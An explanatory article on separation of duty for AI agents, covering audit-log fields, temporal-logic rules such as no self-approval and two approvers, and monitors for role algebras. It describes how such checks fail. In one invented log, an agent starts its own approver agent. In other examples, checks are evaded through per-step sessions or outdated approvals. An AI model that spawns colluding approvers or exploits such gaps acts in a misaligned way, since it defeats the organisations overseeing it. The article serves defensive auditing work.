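# Separation of duty for AI agents: stating the rules as properties of action logs, and what checking the logs can guarantee

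## What is separation of duty, and what does an AI agent's log contain?

Separation of duty is a rule from accounting and computer security that no single party may carry out every step of a sensitive task. Accountants often call it segregation of duties. For example, one employee enters a request to pay a supplier, and a different employee must review and approve it before the money is sent. Some firms apply the same rule by requiring two signatures on a cheque.

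Separation of duty is meant to ensure that fraud or error gets through only if two people fail together. Simon and Zurko (1997), in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, give the example of purchase orders. An employee who can both create and approve an order can easily make up a fake one and take the money. If different people must create and approve orders, the same theft requires at least two conspirators, which carries a much higher risk of exposure. Similarly, a mistyped amount gets through only if the approver also misses it. Two people can still agree to steal, though, and the rule adds very little protection if the approver signs everything unread.

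In computing, the idea goes back to 1973, when the computer scientist Roger Needham observed that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs only one. Saltzer and Schroeder credited him in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which included the idea among its eight design principles as "separation of privilege". Once the lock is shut, its owner can give the two keys to different programs, organisations or individuals, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. The principle therefore applied to programs as well as people from the start. The paper's examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people both give the correct command. Separation of privilege is somewhat broader than separation of duty, because it covers any system that requires two or more conditions before it allows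 access. A password and a door badge would satisfy it even if one person carried both, whereas separation of duty also requires the conditions to depend on different parties.

David Clark and David Wilson gave the rule its commercial rationale in 1987, in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. Military computer security was then mostly about who may read secrets, whereas a business cares at least as much about whether its accounts are accurate. A computer cannot establish that by itself, because it cannot observe the outside world directly. It can check that a ledger adds up, but not that forty chairs arrived at the warehouse. Clark and Wilson proposed dividing a process into steps and giving each step to a different person, so that one person orders the chairs, another records the delivery and another pays the bill. If the records then agree, either the chairs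 arrived or several people lied consistently. Simon and Zurko report that Clark and Wilson also suggested choosing the people for an operation at random, so that people who wanted to collude would be assigned to the same operation only by chance. On this view, the second person's approval is evidence of what happened as well as permission to proceed.

### Principals, permissions and roles

A computer system deals with people only through accounts and credentials. An identity that a system can authenticate is called a *principal*. Saltzer and Schroeder define a principal as the entity that receives authorisations and hence as "the unit of accountability". Examples are an employee's user account, the service account that runs the nightly backup, and the credential that a company issues to an AI agent. A *permission* is a particular form of allowed access, such as reading a file or approving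 a payment.

Each principal has a *controlling party*, the person or organisation whose decisions the principal carries out. One party may control several principals, as when an employee has three accounts. Several individuals may also share one principal, which Saltzer and Schroeder called a "protection group". For this reason, Simon and Zurko insist that duties be separated between users and not merely between principals. This requirement is much harder to apply when the principals are agents.

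Large organisations usually manage permissions through *role-based access control*, in which an administrator gives permissions to roles and assigns roles to users. Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992), in *Role-Based Access Controls*, use the example of a hospital, where the doctor role includes permission to prescribe medicine and the pharmacist role includes permission to dispense it but not prescribe it. When a new doctor arrives, the administrator adds them to the doctor role. A doctor cannot pass the permission to prescribe on to a nurse, because it belongs to the role and the hospital decides who has that role.

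Their formal version has three rules. Let *s* be a subject (whoever or whatever is acting) and *t* a transaction, meaning a program together with the data it works on. Write AR(*s*) for the role that *s* is currently using, RA(*s*) for the roles open to *s*, TA(*r*) for the transactions that role *r* allows, and exec(*s*, *t*) for the statement that *s* can execute *t* now. Then, for every *s* and *t*:

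- exec(*s*, *t*) ⇒ AR(*s*) ≠ ∅. A subject without an active role can execute nothing.
- AR(*s*) ⊆ RA(*s*). A subject can take on only roles that are open to it.
- exec(*s*, *t*) ⇒ *t* ∈ TA(AR(*s*)). A subject can execute only what its active role allows.

Holding the right role is necessary for executing a transaction but not sufficient, so further restrictions can be added. Separation of duty is one such restriction. Under it, no individual may execute all the transactions in certain sets. Ferraiolo and Kuhn give initiating and authorising a payment as the most common example. An organisation can apply the rule once, when it assigns the roles, by giving no one both. Or it can let the same person hold both roles and forbid them only to authorise a payment they initiated. The second arrangement is more practical for a small office, but checking it requires a record of who did what to each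 payment, as well as a list of roles.

### How an agent works, and what it leaves behind

An AI *agent* is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, which are software functions that act on other systems. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the model, called the harness, combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools into one input. The model replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as running a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a call, the harness executes it, adds the result to the input and queries the model again. This repeats until the model gives a final answer.

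A single user request may lead to hundreds of tool calls. Nobody specifies the sequence in advance, because each call depends on what the earlier ones returned. If the tools include a company's payment system, the same loop that edits code can also request or approve payments.

The loop records each tool call in the conversation. In Bolin's example, a call is an entry with a type, the name of the tool, the arguments and a call identifier, and a second entry with the same identifier holds the output. These entries are enough for the model to continue, but an auditor also needs to know the identity under which the agent acted, the time and the piece of business that the call belonged to, and the sample entries have no fields for these. The name of the tool can also be uninformative. In the example it is "shell", a tool that runs whatever command the model supplies, so anything specific about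 the action is in the arguments. The conversation is not a permanent record either, because Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items representing what happened so far when it grows past a set length. An organisation that wants to check its agents afterwards therefore has to keep a separate and fuller record.

Some terms help in describing that record. An *event* is one recorded action. A *trace* is the finite sequence of events that a run actually produced, and a *log* is the stored record of a trace, which may be incomplete or wrong. A *case* is one instance of a task, such as the handling of one invoice, within which duties must be separate. Here is an invented but plausible log from an accounts department that uses agents:

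| Time | Principal | Action | Object | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:07 | agent-17 | read_document | invoice-4412.pdf | invoice 4412 |
| 10:02:31 | agent-17 | request_payment | payment 908 | invoice 4412 |
| 10:02:40 | agent-17 | start_agent | agent-18 | invoice 4412 |
| 10:03:15 | agent-18 | approve_payment | payment 908 | invoice 4412 |
| 10:03:16 | payment-service | send_payment | payment 908 | invoice 4412 |

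To test the payment rule on this log, a checker looks for a request and an approval in the same case and compares their principals. Here the principals are different, agent-17 and agent-18, so the log passes. This result is less reassuring given the third line, which shows that the requester started its own approver half a minute before the approval.

A checker needs every column. The rule compares the principals. The action has to name the business operation, because a record of reads and writes is often not enough. Ferraiolo and Kuhn point out that a bank teller who enters a deposit and an accounting supervisor who enters a correction need the same access to the same files. The teller and the supervisor run different programs and write different values, so their actions would look identical in a log of file accesses. The object identifies which payment an approval was for. The time puts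 the events in order, which matters because an approval that comes after the transfer is worthless. The case keeps a checker from raising an alarm when agent-17 requests payment of one invoice and properly approves another.

Existing standards for logs cover some of these columns better than others. *Audit and Accountability*, from FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, requires an audit record to include the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome and the identity of those involved. The outcome is a useful addition, because an approval that the payment system refused should not count as an approval. (The invented log doesn't need this column because it includes only actions that took effect.) FedRAMP's list has no separate entry for the case.

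Conventions written for AI agents come somewhat closer. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a shared vocabulary for software that records what agents do, is still marked as in development. It requires the name of the operation and adds identifiers for the agent and the conversation when these are available. However, those identify a piece of software and a session, not a person or an invoice.

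*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), a September 2026 draft proposal for the body that sets internet standards, is the best fit. It includes a sample record of an agent adding an event to a calendar. The record has an actor (agent-42), a user on whose behalf the agent acted (user-123), a target, an operation, a timestamp and a trace identifier that links all the records stemming from one request. The "on behalf of" field is a first attempt to record the controlling party in the log. A trace is similar to a case, but it can cover many cases or only part of one. A manager who asks an agent to pay this week's invoices starts one trace that covers dozens of cases, and an invoice that one agent enters on Monday and another approves on Wednesday may be spread over two traces. A checker that treats each trace as a case would compare events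 from different invoices in the first example and fail to connect the entry with the approval in the second.

### Why older workflow software made this easier

In the systems that security researchers studied in the 1980s and 1990s, a log with all five columns filled in was usually enough to show that duties were separated. The reasons are fairly specific to those systems, and may not apply when software chooses the steps.

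Sandhu (1990), in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, uses the example of issuing a cheque. A clerk prepares a voucher, a supervisor approves it, and a different clerk issues the cheque. The computer stores a short expression with the voucher that lists these steps and the role required for each. As each person completes a step, their name replaces the role. If Tom has prepared the voucher and Dick has approved it, the system won't let Tom issue the cheque, but it will let Harry, another clerk, do so. The expression constrains who can take each step, and once all the steps are done it is the complete history of the voucher. Sandhu took the idea from paper forms, which carry the signatures on them, whereas a database usually stores a record separately from its audit trail.

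Much of the difficulty disappears in this setting. The designer has fixed the steps in advance, so a voucher's history has a known maximum length, about a dozen steps in practice, and a checker knows which steps to compare. Each voucher is one case, and the names in its history belong to employees whom the firm can question or dismiss. Sandhu also lets programs change a long-lived object, such as an account, only as a side effect of a step on a voucher, so no money moves without a voucher. An agent with a general-purpose tool may find another way to the same result unless it is similarly restricted.

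Kühlewind and Birkholz similarly contrast agent systems with classic delegated workflows, where changes in who may do what were explicit and predefined. In agent systems, these changes arise during the run, as agents make decisions, hand parts of the task to other agents and stop to ask a human for approval. They add that traditional logs typically contain a line such as "payment executed" with no clear link to the approvals behind it.

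Sandhu considered what should happen when programs make the decisions, for instance when the approval step is code that checks whether the supplier has delivered. He wanted separate programs to prepare, approve and issue, and a rule that no single programmer may modify all three. Another view at the time was that splitting the task had no benefit in this case, so one program could do all three steps if its programmer did not run it in production. Both approaches shift the separation from the people who perform the steps to the people who write the code, which is reasonable when the code contains the whole decision and a colleague can read it. This works poorly for agents, because the decision to approve comes from a model that no one in the accounts department wrote, and the same model may also have made the request. We can therefore conclude much less about separation from who may edit the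 software than we could in 1990, and have to rely more on the log.

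## How is a separation-of-duty rule written as a condition on a log?

Before a program can check a log, someone has to decide exactly which logs break the rule. For example, the rule could forbid anyone to hold both roles, or it could forbid anyone to approve their own request. Each version requires different records.

### Five versions of the rule

Simon and Zurko collected the versions that earlier authors proposed and added the history-based version themselves. The table describes each version for two roles that an organisation wants to keep apart, such as order creator and order approver.

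| Version | What it forbids | Records needed to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Static | One person belonging to both roles | Who belongs to each role |
| Simple dynamic | One person using both roles at the same time | When each person started and stopped using each role |
| Object-based | One person acting on an object they have already acted on | Who has acted on each object |
| Operational | One person's roles together permitting every action in a task | The actions in the task, the permissions of each role, and who holds it |
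| History-based | One person performing every action in a task on the same object | Who performed which action on which object, and the actions in the task |

An administrator can check the static and operational versions before anyone has done any work, because they concern only what people are permitted to do. Ahn and Sandhu (1999), in *The RSL99 Language for Role-Based Separation of Duty Constraints*, write the static version as |roles(*u*) ∩ *C*| ≤ 1, where *u* is any user and *C* is any set of conflicting roles. This means that a user may hold at most one role from each conflicting set. Their language has no notion of time, so a formula describes a single snapshot of the system. If someone moves from the creators' team to the approvers' team on Tuesday, the snapshots from Monday and Tuesday both pass, but this person can now approve an order that they created on Monday.

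The simple dynamic version has a similar gap. As Simon and Zurko point out, it doesn't stop someone from creating an order, switching roles and then approving it. Schaad and Sohr (2006) applied these versions to a bank's loan process in *A Workflow Instance-based Model-checking Approach to Analysing Organisational Controls*. They note that a checker would also have to look for people who used the two roles one after the other. Without a time limit, though, that check comes close to banning anyone from holding both roles.

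The object-based and history-based versions depend on what people did, so they need a log of actions. In Schaad and Sohr's loan process, for example, a clerk may set the price of a product bundle only if that clerk did not modify that particular offer. The log must therefore identify both the offer and the clerk.

### Why a rule about roles forbids too much

Static rules also hinder ordinary work. *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (Nash and Poland, 1990) describes a purchasing department that handles each invoice in three steps. A data entry clerk enters the invoice, a purchasing officer verifies that the goods arrived at the agreed price, and a supervisor authorises the payment. Under a static rule, only clerks may enter invoices, only officers may verify them and only supervisors may authorise payment.

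Real departments don't usually work like this. If there is a backlog, an officer with nothing else to do will enter some invoices, and a supervisor may verify an especially complicated one. But officers never verify invoices they entered themselves. Nash and Poland therefore proposed the object-based rule, under which a user may perform a step on an item if they have permission for that kind of step and have performed no other step on that item.

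Role-based access control cannot express this rule without some record of what people have done. *A temporal-logic extension of role-based access control covering dynamic separation of duties* (Mossakowski, Drouineaud and Sohr, 2003) shows this with the same invoices. The standard model covers only which roles a person is using and what those roles allow. The closest available rule is that nobody may use roles that would let them perform two different operations on the same invoice. But the supervisor role allows all three operations on every invoice, so nobody could ever use it. Splitting the role into smaller ones doesn't help as long as there are fewer roles than permissions, where a permission is one operation on one invoice, so a department would need to create new roles for each new invoice.

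Their solution is to add a record of executed operations. Write exec(*u*, *a*, *o*) for the statement that user *u* executed operation *a* on object *o*. The object-based rule is then that, for all *u*, *a*, *b* and *o*,

exec(*u*, *a*, *o*) ∧ exec(*u*, *b*, *o*) → *a* = *b*.

In words, a user performs at most one kind of operation on any given object.

Nash and Poland suggested a compact way to store this history. Each invoice carries a label with one slot for each kind of step, and the system writes a user's ID into the slot when they complete that step. Before allowing a step, the system checks that the user's ID is not in any other slot. If someone changes the invoice in a way that invalidates an earlier step, the system clears that step's slot and somebody has to repeat the step.

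Nash and Poland also had a solution for lunch breaks, when the only person present who can authorise a payment may have already verified the invoice. A colleague who is allowed to verify invoices can repeat the verification, and the colleague's ID replaces the first verifier's. They compare this to crossing out a signature and having someone else sign. They warn that without some such arrangement, staff will get around the rule by borrowing passwords.

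After the swap, the label holds two different IDs and appears to satisfy the rule. But the full log still shows one supervisor verifying and authorising the same invoice, so a checker that applied the object-based rule to every event would report a violation. Whoever writes the rule has to decide whether a later signature can replace an earlier one.

### The history matrix

Simon and Zurko use a more general record than the label, a table indexed by principal, action and target (the object acted on). The entry *H*(*p*, *a*, *o*) is 1 if principal *p* has performed action *a* on target *o*, and 0 otherwise. Under the object-based rule, a system refuses any request by *p* to act on *o* if *H*(*p*, *b*, *o*) is already 1 for some action *b*. Under the history-based rule, it refuses a request that would make *H*(*p*, *a*, *o*) equal to 1 for every action *a* in the task.

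The history-based rule works well if the task is only to create and approve an order, but it is very weak for longer tasks. In the accounts department's log, a payment service sends every payment, so no agent can perform all the actions in the task, and an agent can approve its own requests without breaking the rule. Crampton (2003), in *Specifying and Enforcing Constraints in Role-Based Access Control*, avoids this by listing the combinations to forbid. For example, no user may both raise and issue the same cheque. An organisation can forbid the pair "request and approve" in the same way, whatever other steps the task includes.

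The system in *Relationships, Paths and Principal Matching* (2015) allows an action if the user has not already performed a *different* action in the forbidden set on the same object. Under this wording, one user can approve the same payment twice. The matrix does not show the repeat either, because the entry is already 1 after the first approval. A rule that requires two approvers should therefore count the principals who have approved, not the approvals.

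Some rules also depend on the sequence of actions. Simon and Zurko call actions order-dependent if they must happen in sequence, such as creating an order before approving it. If a policy requires two approvals and it doesn't matter which comes first, the approvals are order-independent. Many policies include both kinds. In their example, two different people must approve an order after it is created and before anyone ships it. The person who ships it can be the creator or one of the approvers, because three people have already been involved.

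A system that checks the matrix before each action can easily enforce such a sequence, because when someone asks to approve an order, a 1 for its creation can only have come from an earlier event. An auditor who receives the matrix afterwards can't determine the sequence from the matrix alone, because the same actions produce the same 1s in any sequence.

### Always, once and since

Temporal logic is a precise way to write conditions that depend on order. *Policy Monitoring in First-Order Temporal Logic* (Basin, Klaedtke and Müller, 2010) uses a version of it to check business and security policies. This version is "first-order" because its formulas can refer to all principals (∀) or to some principal (∃) without listing them. Basin and colleagues point out that a system has finitely many users at any moment but usually no limit on how many it will have over time. This is especially true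 of systems whose agents can start other agents.

Number the events in a log 1, 2, 3 and so on. Three operators are enough for the rules below:

- ALWAYS φ means that φ holds at every event in the log.
- ONCE φ holds at event *i* if φ holds at *i* or at some earlier event.
- φ SINCE ψ holds at event *i* if ψ holds at some event *j*, where *j* ≤ *i*, and φ holds at every event after *j* up to and including *i*.

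SINCE is useful for states that last for a while, such as being someone's manager, as opposed to events such as approving a report. Basin and colleagues represent the state by its start and end, so that *m* is *a*'s manager now if no end event for the pair has occurred SINCE the start event. This works only if the log includes both kinds of event. Similarly, checking whether an agent was entitled to approve payments last Thursday requires a record of when it gained and lost the role that allows this.

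The operators can also have time limits. For instance, a company may require an approval within the 10 days before publication, so that nobody relies on an old approval.

The scope of such a formula is easy to get wrong. In talk slides also titled *Policy Monitoring in First-order Temporal Logic*, Basin writes the object-based rule for actions within a single session. A person who does both actions but logs out in between does not break this rule, and neither would an agent that opened a new session for each step. That may be fine for some systems, but it is not the rule Nash and Poland intended.

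*The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) describes a program that checks a log step by step against a formula in this logic.

### Three rules for one payment

Suppose agent-17 requests a payment of 48,000 euros to a supplier and then corrects the supplier's account number. Two other principals, agent-22 and agent-31, must approve the payment before the payment service releases the money.

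The log now needs to show the content of the payment at each step. Here *v1* stands for 48,000 euros to the account that agent-17 first entered, and *v2* for 48,000 euros to the corrected account. The events are request(*p*, *c*, *v*), edit(*p*, *c*, *v*), approve(*p*, *c*, *v*) and release(*p*, *c*, *v*), where *p* is the principal, *c* the case and *v* the content, which for an edit is the new content. The formulas omit an argument when its value doesn't matter, so request(*p*, *c*) means that *p* requested a payment in case *c*, whatever its content. Each event has its own position in the log, so an approval and a release never coincide.

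Rule (a), *no self-approval*, is that whoever created a case may never approve it:

ALWAYS ∀*p*, *c*: approve(*p*, *c*) → ¬ ONCE request(*p*, *c*)

In words, rule (a) requires that a principal who approves a case has not requested it earlier. Simon and Zurko's rule for purchase orders instead requires that someone other than the approver has created the order. The two rules are equivalent if each order has one creator. If two agents each submit a request in the same case, either can approve the payment under Simon and Zurko's wording, because the other also counts as a creator, but neither can under rule (a). Rule (a) doesn't cover a principal who approves a case first and requests it afterwards. If the payment system allows that sequence, the rule needs a second formula with "approve" and "request" swapped.

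Rule (b), *two approvers*, is that a release needs earlier approvals from two different principals, neither of them the requester:

ALWAYS ∀*c*: release(*c*) → ∃*p*, *q*: *p* ≠ *q* ∧ ONCE approve(*p*, *c*) ∧ ONCE approve(*q*, *c*) ∧ ¬ ONCE request(*p*, *c*) ∧ ¬ ONCE request(*q*, *c*)

Checking this rule requires the requester's name, which not every system records. Nash and Poland describe a hand-held device for authenticating payment instructions between banks. The device required approval from one officer in a Green team and one in a Yellow team, in either order. The clerks who typed in the instructions did not log in, since the officers were responsible for checking the clerks' work. The device's records could prove that two officers had approved an instruction, but not that neither had typed it in.

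Rule (c), *current approvals*, is that those approvals must cover the same content as the release and come after its last edit:

ALWAYS ∀*c*, *v*: release(*c*, *v*) → ∀*p*: (ONCE approve(*p*, *c*) → (¬ edit(*c*) SINCE approve(*p*, *c*, *v*)))

When the payment service releases a payment, everyone who has approved the case must have approved exactly the released content, and no one may have edited it since. Nash and Poland's label has a similar effect when the system clears a slot after a change.

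Rule (c) compares both content and time because either comparison alone can fail. An approver may be looking at an old copy of the payment and approve *v1* after the edit to *v2*. The approval is recent, but it is for the wrong account. Or someone may change the account number and then change it back. The earlier approvals match the released content again, though nobody has looked at the payment since the edits. Some organisations might be happy to accept the second case, and they could drop the time condition. (Whether the approver really saw the content that the log attributes to the approval is a separate question, which the formula cannot answer.)

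Rule (c) requires a current approval from everyone who has approved because requiring only one could let a payment through with an outdated second approval. Suppose agent-22 and agent-31 both approved *v1*, and only agent-22 approved again after the edit. Under the weaker rule, the log would pass, because agent-31's outdated approval would still count towards rule (b) and agent-22's new one would satisfy rule (c). The stricter rule prevents this, but it also blocks the payment if someone approves an early draft and then goes on holiday, even if two other people approve the final version. An organisation that wants to avoid such delays can merge rules (b) and (c) into one formula, which requires two different principals who did not request the payment and who each gave a current approval of the released content.

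### Checking four logs

The table shows one log that complies with all three rules and three logs that each break exactly one. All the events belong to the same case.

| Event | Compliant | Self-approval | One approver twice | Outdated approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | agent-17 requests *v1* | agent-17 requests *v1* | agent-17 requests *v1* | agent-17 requests *v1* |
| 2 | agent-17 edits to *v2* | agent-17 edits to *v2* | agent-17 edits to *v2* | agent-22 approves *v1* |
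| 3 | agent-22 approves *v2* | agent-22 approves *v2* | agent-22 approves *v2* | agent-17 edits to *v2* |
| 4 | agent-31 approves *v2* | agent-17 approves *v2* | agent-22 approves *v2* | agent-31 approves *v2* |
| 5 | payment service releases *v2* | agent-31 approves *v2* | payment service releases *v2* | payment service releases *v2* |
| 6 | | payment service releases *v2* | | |

In the compliant log, events 1 and 2 cannot break any of the rules because the rules apply only to approvals and releases. At events 3 and 4, the checker looks for an earlier request by agent-22 and agent-31 respectively. The only request is agent-17's, so rule (a) holds. By event 5, two different principals have approved the payment and neither requested it, so rule (b) holds. Both approved *v2*, and no edit follows event 2, so rule (c) holds.

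The self-approval log breaks rule (a) at event 4, where agent-17 approves a case that it requested at event 1. No later event can undo the violation. The other two rules still hold at event 6 because agent-22 and agent-31 have both approved *v2*, so agent-17's approval isn't needed. Rule (a) is useful even though rule (b) never counts the requester's approval, because checking rule (a) reveals the self-approval before any money moves. Rule (a) also matters if an approval has effects of its own, for example if other agents treat an approved invoice as genuine.

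In the third log, agent-22 approves the payment at both event 3 and event 4. Rule (a) holds because agent-22 requested nothing. The release at event 5 breaks rule (b), which requires two different approvers, *p* and *q*, because agent-22 is the only approver. A program that only counted approvals would find two and allow the release. Rule (c) holds because agent-22 has approved the current content.

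In the last log, agent-22 approves *v1* at event 2, agent-17 changes the account number at event 3, and agent-31 approves *v2* at event 4. No agent approves its own request, and by event 5 two different agents have approved the case, so rules (a) and (b) hold. Rule (c) fails at event 5 because agent-22 never approved *v2*, which pays a different account from *v1*. The edit itself did not break any rule, and the log would have complied if agent-22 had approved *v2* before the release.

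This last log also shows that the history matrix can miss an outdated approval. If the payment is the target, the compliant log and the outdated-approval log produce identical matrices. In both, agent-17 has requested and edited the payment, agent-22 and agent-31 have approved it, and the payment service has released it. Treating *v1* and *v2* as separate targets would distinguish the two logs. But if someone changed the account number and then changed it back, the matrix still would not show whether the approvals came before or after those edits.

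Crampton thinks that rules about order do not belong in separation of duty. A finance application is unlikely to let anyone issue a cheque that nobody has raised, so the application can enforce the order and the security rule need only list the forbidden combinations. This is a reasonable way to keep rules simple when the application fixes the sequence of steps. It doesn't help with the outdated approval unless the application also blocks edits after approval or cancels earlier approvals.

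All three rules have another gap. Suppose that agent-22, instead of agent-17, changes the account number at event 2 of the compliant log. Agent-22 then approves its own change, agent-31 approves it too, and the log passes even though only one other agent has checked where the money is going. This log would fail the object-based rule, because agent-22 had already acted on the payment before approving it. A simple fix is to replace "request" with "request or edit" in rules (a) and (b). An approver who corrects a typing error would then need someone else to approve the payment, which is inconvenient but probably right for a payment of 48,000 euros.

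### When an ordering rule becomes separation of duty

It is easy to write a rule that looks like separation of duty but concerns only order. For example:

ALWAYS ∀*c*: release(*c*) → ONCE approve(*c*)

This formula requires that someone approved the payment before its release. If agent-17 handles every step itself, including the request and approval, the log still passes, because the formula never compares one principal with another. Basin and colleagues give a similar formula, which requires every published business report to have an earlier approval, and call it too simplistic. In their improved version, an accountant must publish the report, and someone who was the accountant's manager at the time must have approved it within the previous 10 days.

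Even the improved version does not explicitly require the manager and the accountant to be different people. It works if nobody is their own manager. If a faulty staff database lists the head of accounts as their own manager, the head of accounts can approve and publish a report alone without breaking the rule. Adding the condition *m* ≠ *a*, where *m* is the manager and *a* the accountant, would prevent this.

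A log can satisfy the condition on order but not the condition on identity, or the reverse. If agent-22 and agent-31 approve the payment an hour after its release, the right number of agents have been involved but the approvals are useless. Mossakowski and colleagues write separate formulas for the two conditions in their version of the invoice example. Some require entering, verifying and authorising to happen in that order, and another limits each user to one operation per invoice.

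A rule can require more than different identities. Ahn and Sandhu let an organisation define sets of conflicting users, such as members of the same family, so that one should not approve a purchase order that another prepared. Rule (b) could replace *p* ≠ *q* with the condition that *p* and *q* are different and do not conflict, and also require that neither conflicts with the requester. An organisation could also treat an agent and any agent it started as conflicting, provided that the log or some other record shows which agent started which.

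Without such a record, the formulas can compare only the names in the log. Simon and Zurko faced this problem with people who had several accounts. Their software let administrators group all of one person's accounts under a single "actor" and apply the rules to actors. But the software could not confirm that a grouping was complete, so administrators had to establish that by other means.

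## How are rules about teams and changing roles defined, and how hard are they to check?

The formulas for the 48,000-euro payment name its steps, but the person who sets a rule may not know the steps of the task. For example, a security officer may decide that two managers must be involved in releasing a confidential document without knowing how staff retrieve, prepare and send it. Li and Wang (2008), in *Beyond Separation of Duty*, proposed an algebra for describing the team that must take part in a task, whatever its steps. This is attractive for agents because often nobody knows their steps in advance.

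### Describing a team

Basin, Burri and Karjoth (2011), in *Dynamic Enforcement of Abstract Separation of Duty Constraints*, use the algebra to write the rule "a manager other than Bob, plus an accountant and a clerk":

(Manager ⊓ ¬{Bob}) ⊗ (Accountant ⊙ Clerk)

An expression like this is a *term*. Its basic parts are roles, lists of named people and the keyword All, which stands for any one person. Six operators combine them:

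| Operator | Who satisfies it |
|---|---|
| ¬φ | One person who does not satisfy φ |
| φ ⊓ ψ | A set of people that satisfies both φ and ψ |
| φ ⊔ ψ | A set of people that satisfies φ or ψ |
| φ+ | One or more people, each of whom satisfies φ |
| φ ⊙ ψ | A group that satisfies φ together with a group that satisfies ψ, where the groups may share members |
| φ ⊗ ψ | The same, but the groups may not share members |

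Only ⊗ separates duties. Suppose Ann is a manager, Carla is both an accountant and a clerk, and Dev is a clerk. Ann and Carla satisfy the rule together, because ⊙ lets Carla serve as both the accountant and the clerk. Ann, Carla and Dev also satisfy it, with Dev as the clerk. If Ann also becomes an accountant, she and Dev still can't satisfy the rule together, because ⊗ doesn't let her count as both the manager and the accountant. They could if the rule had ⊙ in place of ⊗.

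Everyone in the set must fill some place in the term, so an extra manager would break this rule. Li and Wang chose this strict reading because "the task requires two accountants" is ambiguous. It could mean exactly two accountants and nobody else (Accountant ⊗ Accountant), two accountants and possibly other people ((Accountant ⊗ Accountant) ⊙ All+), or at least two people, all of them accountants (Accountant ⊗ Accountant+). In the accounts department's log, a payment service sends every payment, so every payment would break the rule under the first and third readings unless the checker ignores that service or gives it the accountant role.

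### From sets of people to traces

Li and Wang defined their terms for sets of people, and a set does not show how much each person did. Basin and colleagues illustrate this with the term {Bob} ⊙ {Bob}, which they intend to mean that Bob must perform two tasks. The set {Bob} satisfies the term, but a monitor needs a rule for which logs correspond to that set. Accepting logs with one task by Bob would break the policy, and accepting logs with any number of tasks by Bob would also allow a log with three.

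Their first fix uses *multisets*, sets that can contain the same member more than once. Now only {{Bob, Bob}} satisfies the term, and this corresponds to logs in which Bob performs exactly two tasks. Each place in a term corresponds to one task, unless a + allows more. The rule about the manager, the accountant and the clerk therefore covers exactly three tasks, and if Carla fills two places, she must perform two of them.

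Multisets still assume that everyone's roles stay the same during the task. *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty* (Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, 2007) gives an example of roles changing, much like the employee who moved from the creators' team to the approvers' team. Bob places an order for goods, and an administrator then replaces his permission to order with permission to authorise payments. Bob can now authorise payment for his own order, although every static check would pass. The paper suggests removing all unfinished orders before revoking the permission, or keeping a history for those orders.

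Basin and colleagues keep a history for every task that includes role changes. A trace in their system contains execution events, which record that a user performed a task, and administrative events, which record that a user gained or lost a role. The monitor can then check each task against the roles that users had at the time.

Their example is a policy that requires a pharmacist to perform one task and someone who is not a pharmacist to perform another, written Pharmacist ⊙ ¬Pharmacist. Alice starts with no roles. She becomes a pharmacist, performs task 1, loses the role and performs task 2. She met the requirement for each task when she performed it, so the trace should satisfy the policy. But the corresponding multiset is {{Alice, Alice}}, which fails whichever list of roles the checker uses. If the list includes Alice as a pharmacist, nobody counts as the non-pharmacist, and if it doesn't,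 nobody counts as the pharmacist.

The trace version solves this by dividing the trace in two, one part for each side of the operator. Each task goes into exactly one part, while role changes go into both, in their original order:

| Event | Part for "Pharmacist" | Part for "¬Pharmacist" |
|---|---|---|
| Alice gains the pharmacist role | included | included |
| Alice performs task 1 | included | |
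| Alice loses the pharmacist role | included | included |
| Alice performs task 2 | | included |

In the left part, Alice is a pharmacist when she performs task 1. In the right part, she has gained and lost the role before she performs task 2. Each part satisfies its side of the term, so the whole trace satisfies the policy.

⊗ also requires that nobody perform tasks in both parts. Alice's trace would fail Pharmacist ⊗ ¬Pharmacist because she appears on both sides. This difference is easy to overlook when writing a rule. Pharmacist ⊙ ¬Pharmacist requires two people when roles are fixed, since nobody can be a pharmacist and not a pharmacist at once, but one person is enough if roles can change. Similarly, if ordering requires a buyer role and paying requires a payer role, the trace of Bob, the employee who changed jobs, satisfies Buyer ⊙ Payer but not Buyer ⊗ Payer.

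Permissions can also change during an agent's run. In *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents that extend themselves, an agent can grant authority to its children but never to itself. The trace would have to record each grant as an administrative event.

### What the correctness theorem guarantees

Basin and colleagues turn each term into a monitor that reads the trace one event at a time. For ⊗, the monitor checks every way of dividing the users into two groups and allows a task if at least one division can still satisfy the term. The monitor always accepts role changes and updates its list of roles.

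Write ✓ for a special event that marks the successful end of a run. Their theorem is that, for every term, every initial assignment of roles and every finite trace *i*,

the monitor accepts *i* followed by ✓ ⇔ *i* satisfies the term.

The left-to-right direction means that a finished run the monitor accepted cannot have broken the rule. The right-to-left direction means that the monitor never blocks a finished run that complied. The second direction matters in practice because a monitor that blocked everything would satisfy the first.

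They tested the approach on a hospital's process for dispensing expensive or experimental drugs. A patient hands in a prescription, a nurse retrieves the patient's record, and a privacy advocate checks whether someone must anonymise the data. Later a pharmacist approves or refuses the request. The rule requires the patient and the privacy advocate to be different people from each other and from everyone else involved. It also bars a nurse called Claire, who has a history of drug abuse, from helping to dispense the drugs, though she may still receive them as a patient.

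In one run, Fritz requests drugs as a patient, and an administrator then makes him a privacy advocate. Role-based access control alone would now let Fritz do the privacy check on his own request. The monitor blocks this because ⊗ requires the patient and the privacy advocate to be different people, and Fritz has already acted as the patient. If Dave is the patient instead, Fritz can do the check after the same role change.

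The guarantee covers only what the term states, and a term doesn't specify who does which task. Basin and colleagues give the example of a payment that accountants prepare, approve and issue, under the rule Accountant ⊗ Accountant+. One accountant can both prepare and approve the payment as long as another issues it, because the rule requires only that at least two accountants take part, though most readers would expect it to separate preparing from approving. Giving the tasks different roles would help only if no one held both roles. To separate a particular pair of steps, an organisation still needs a pairwise rule such as "no self-approval".

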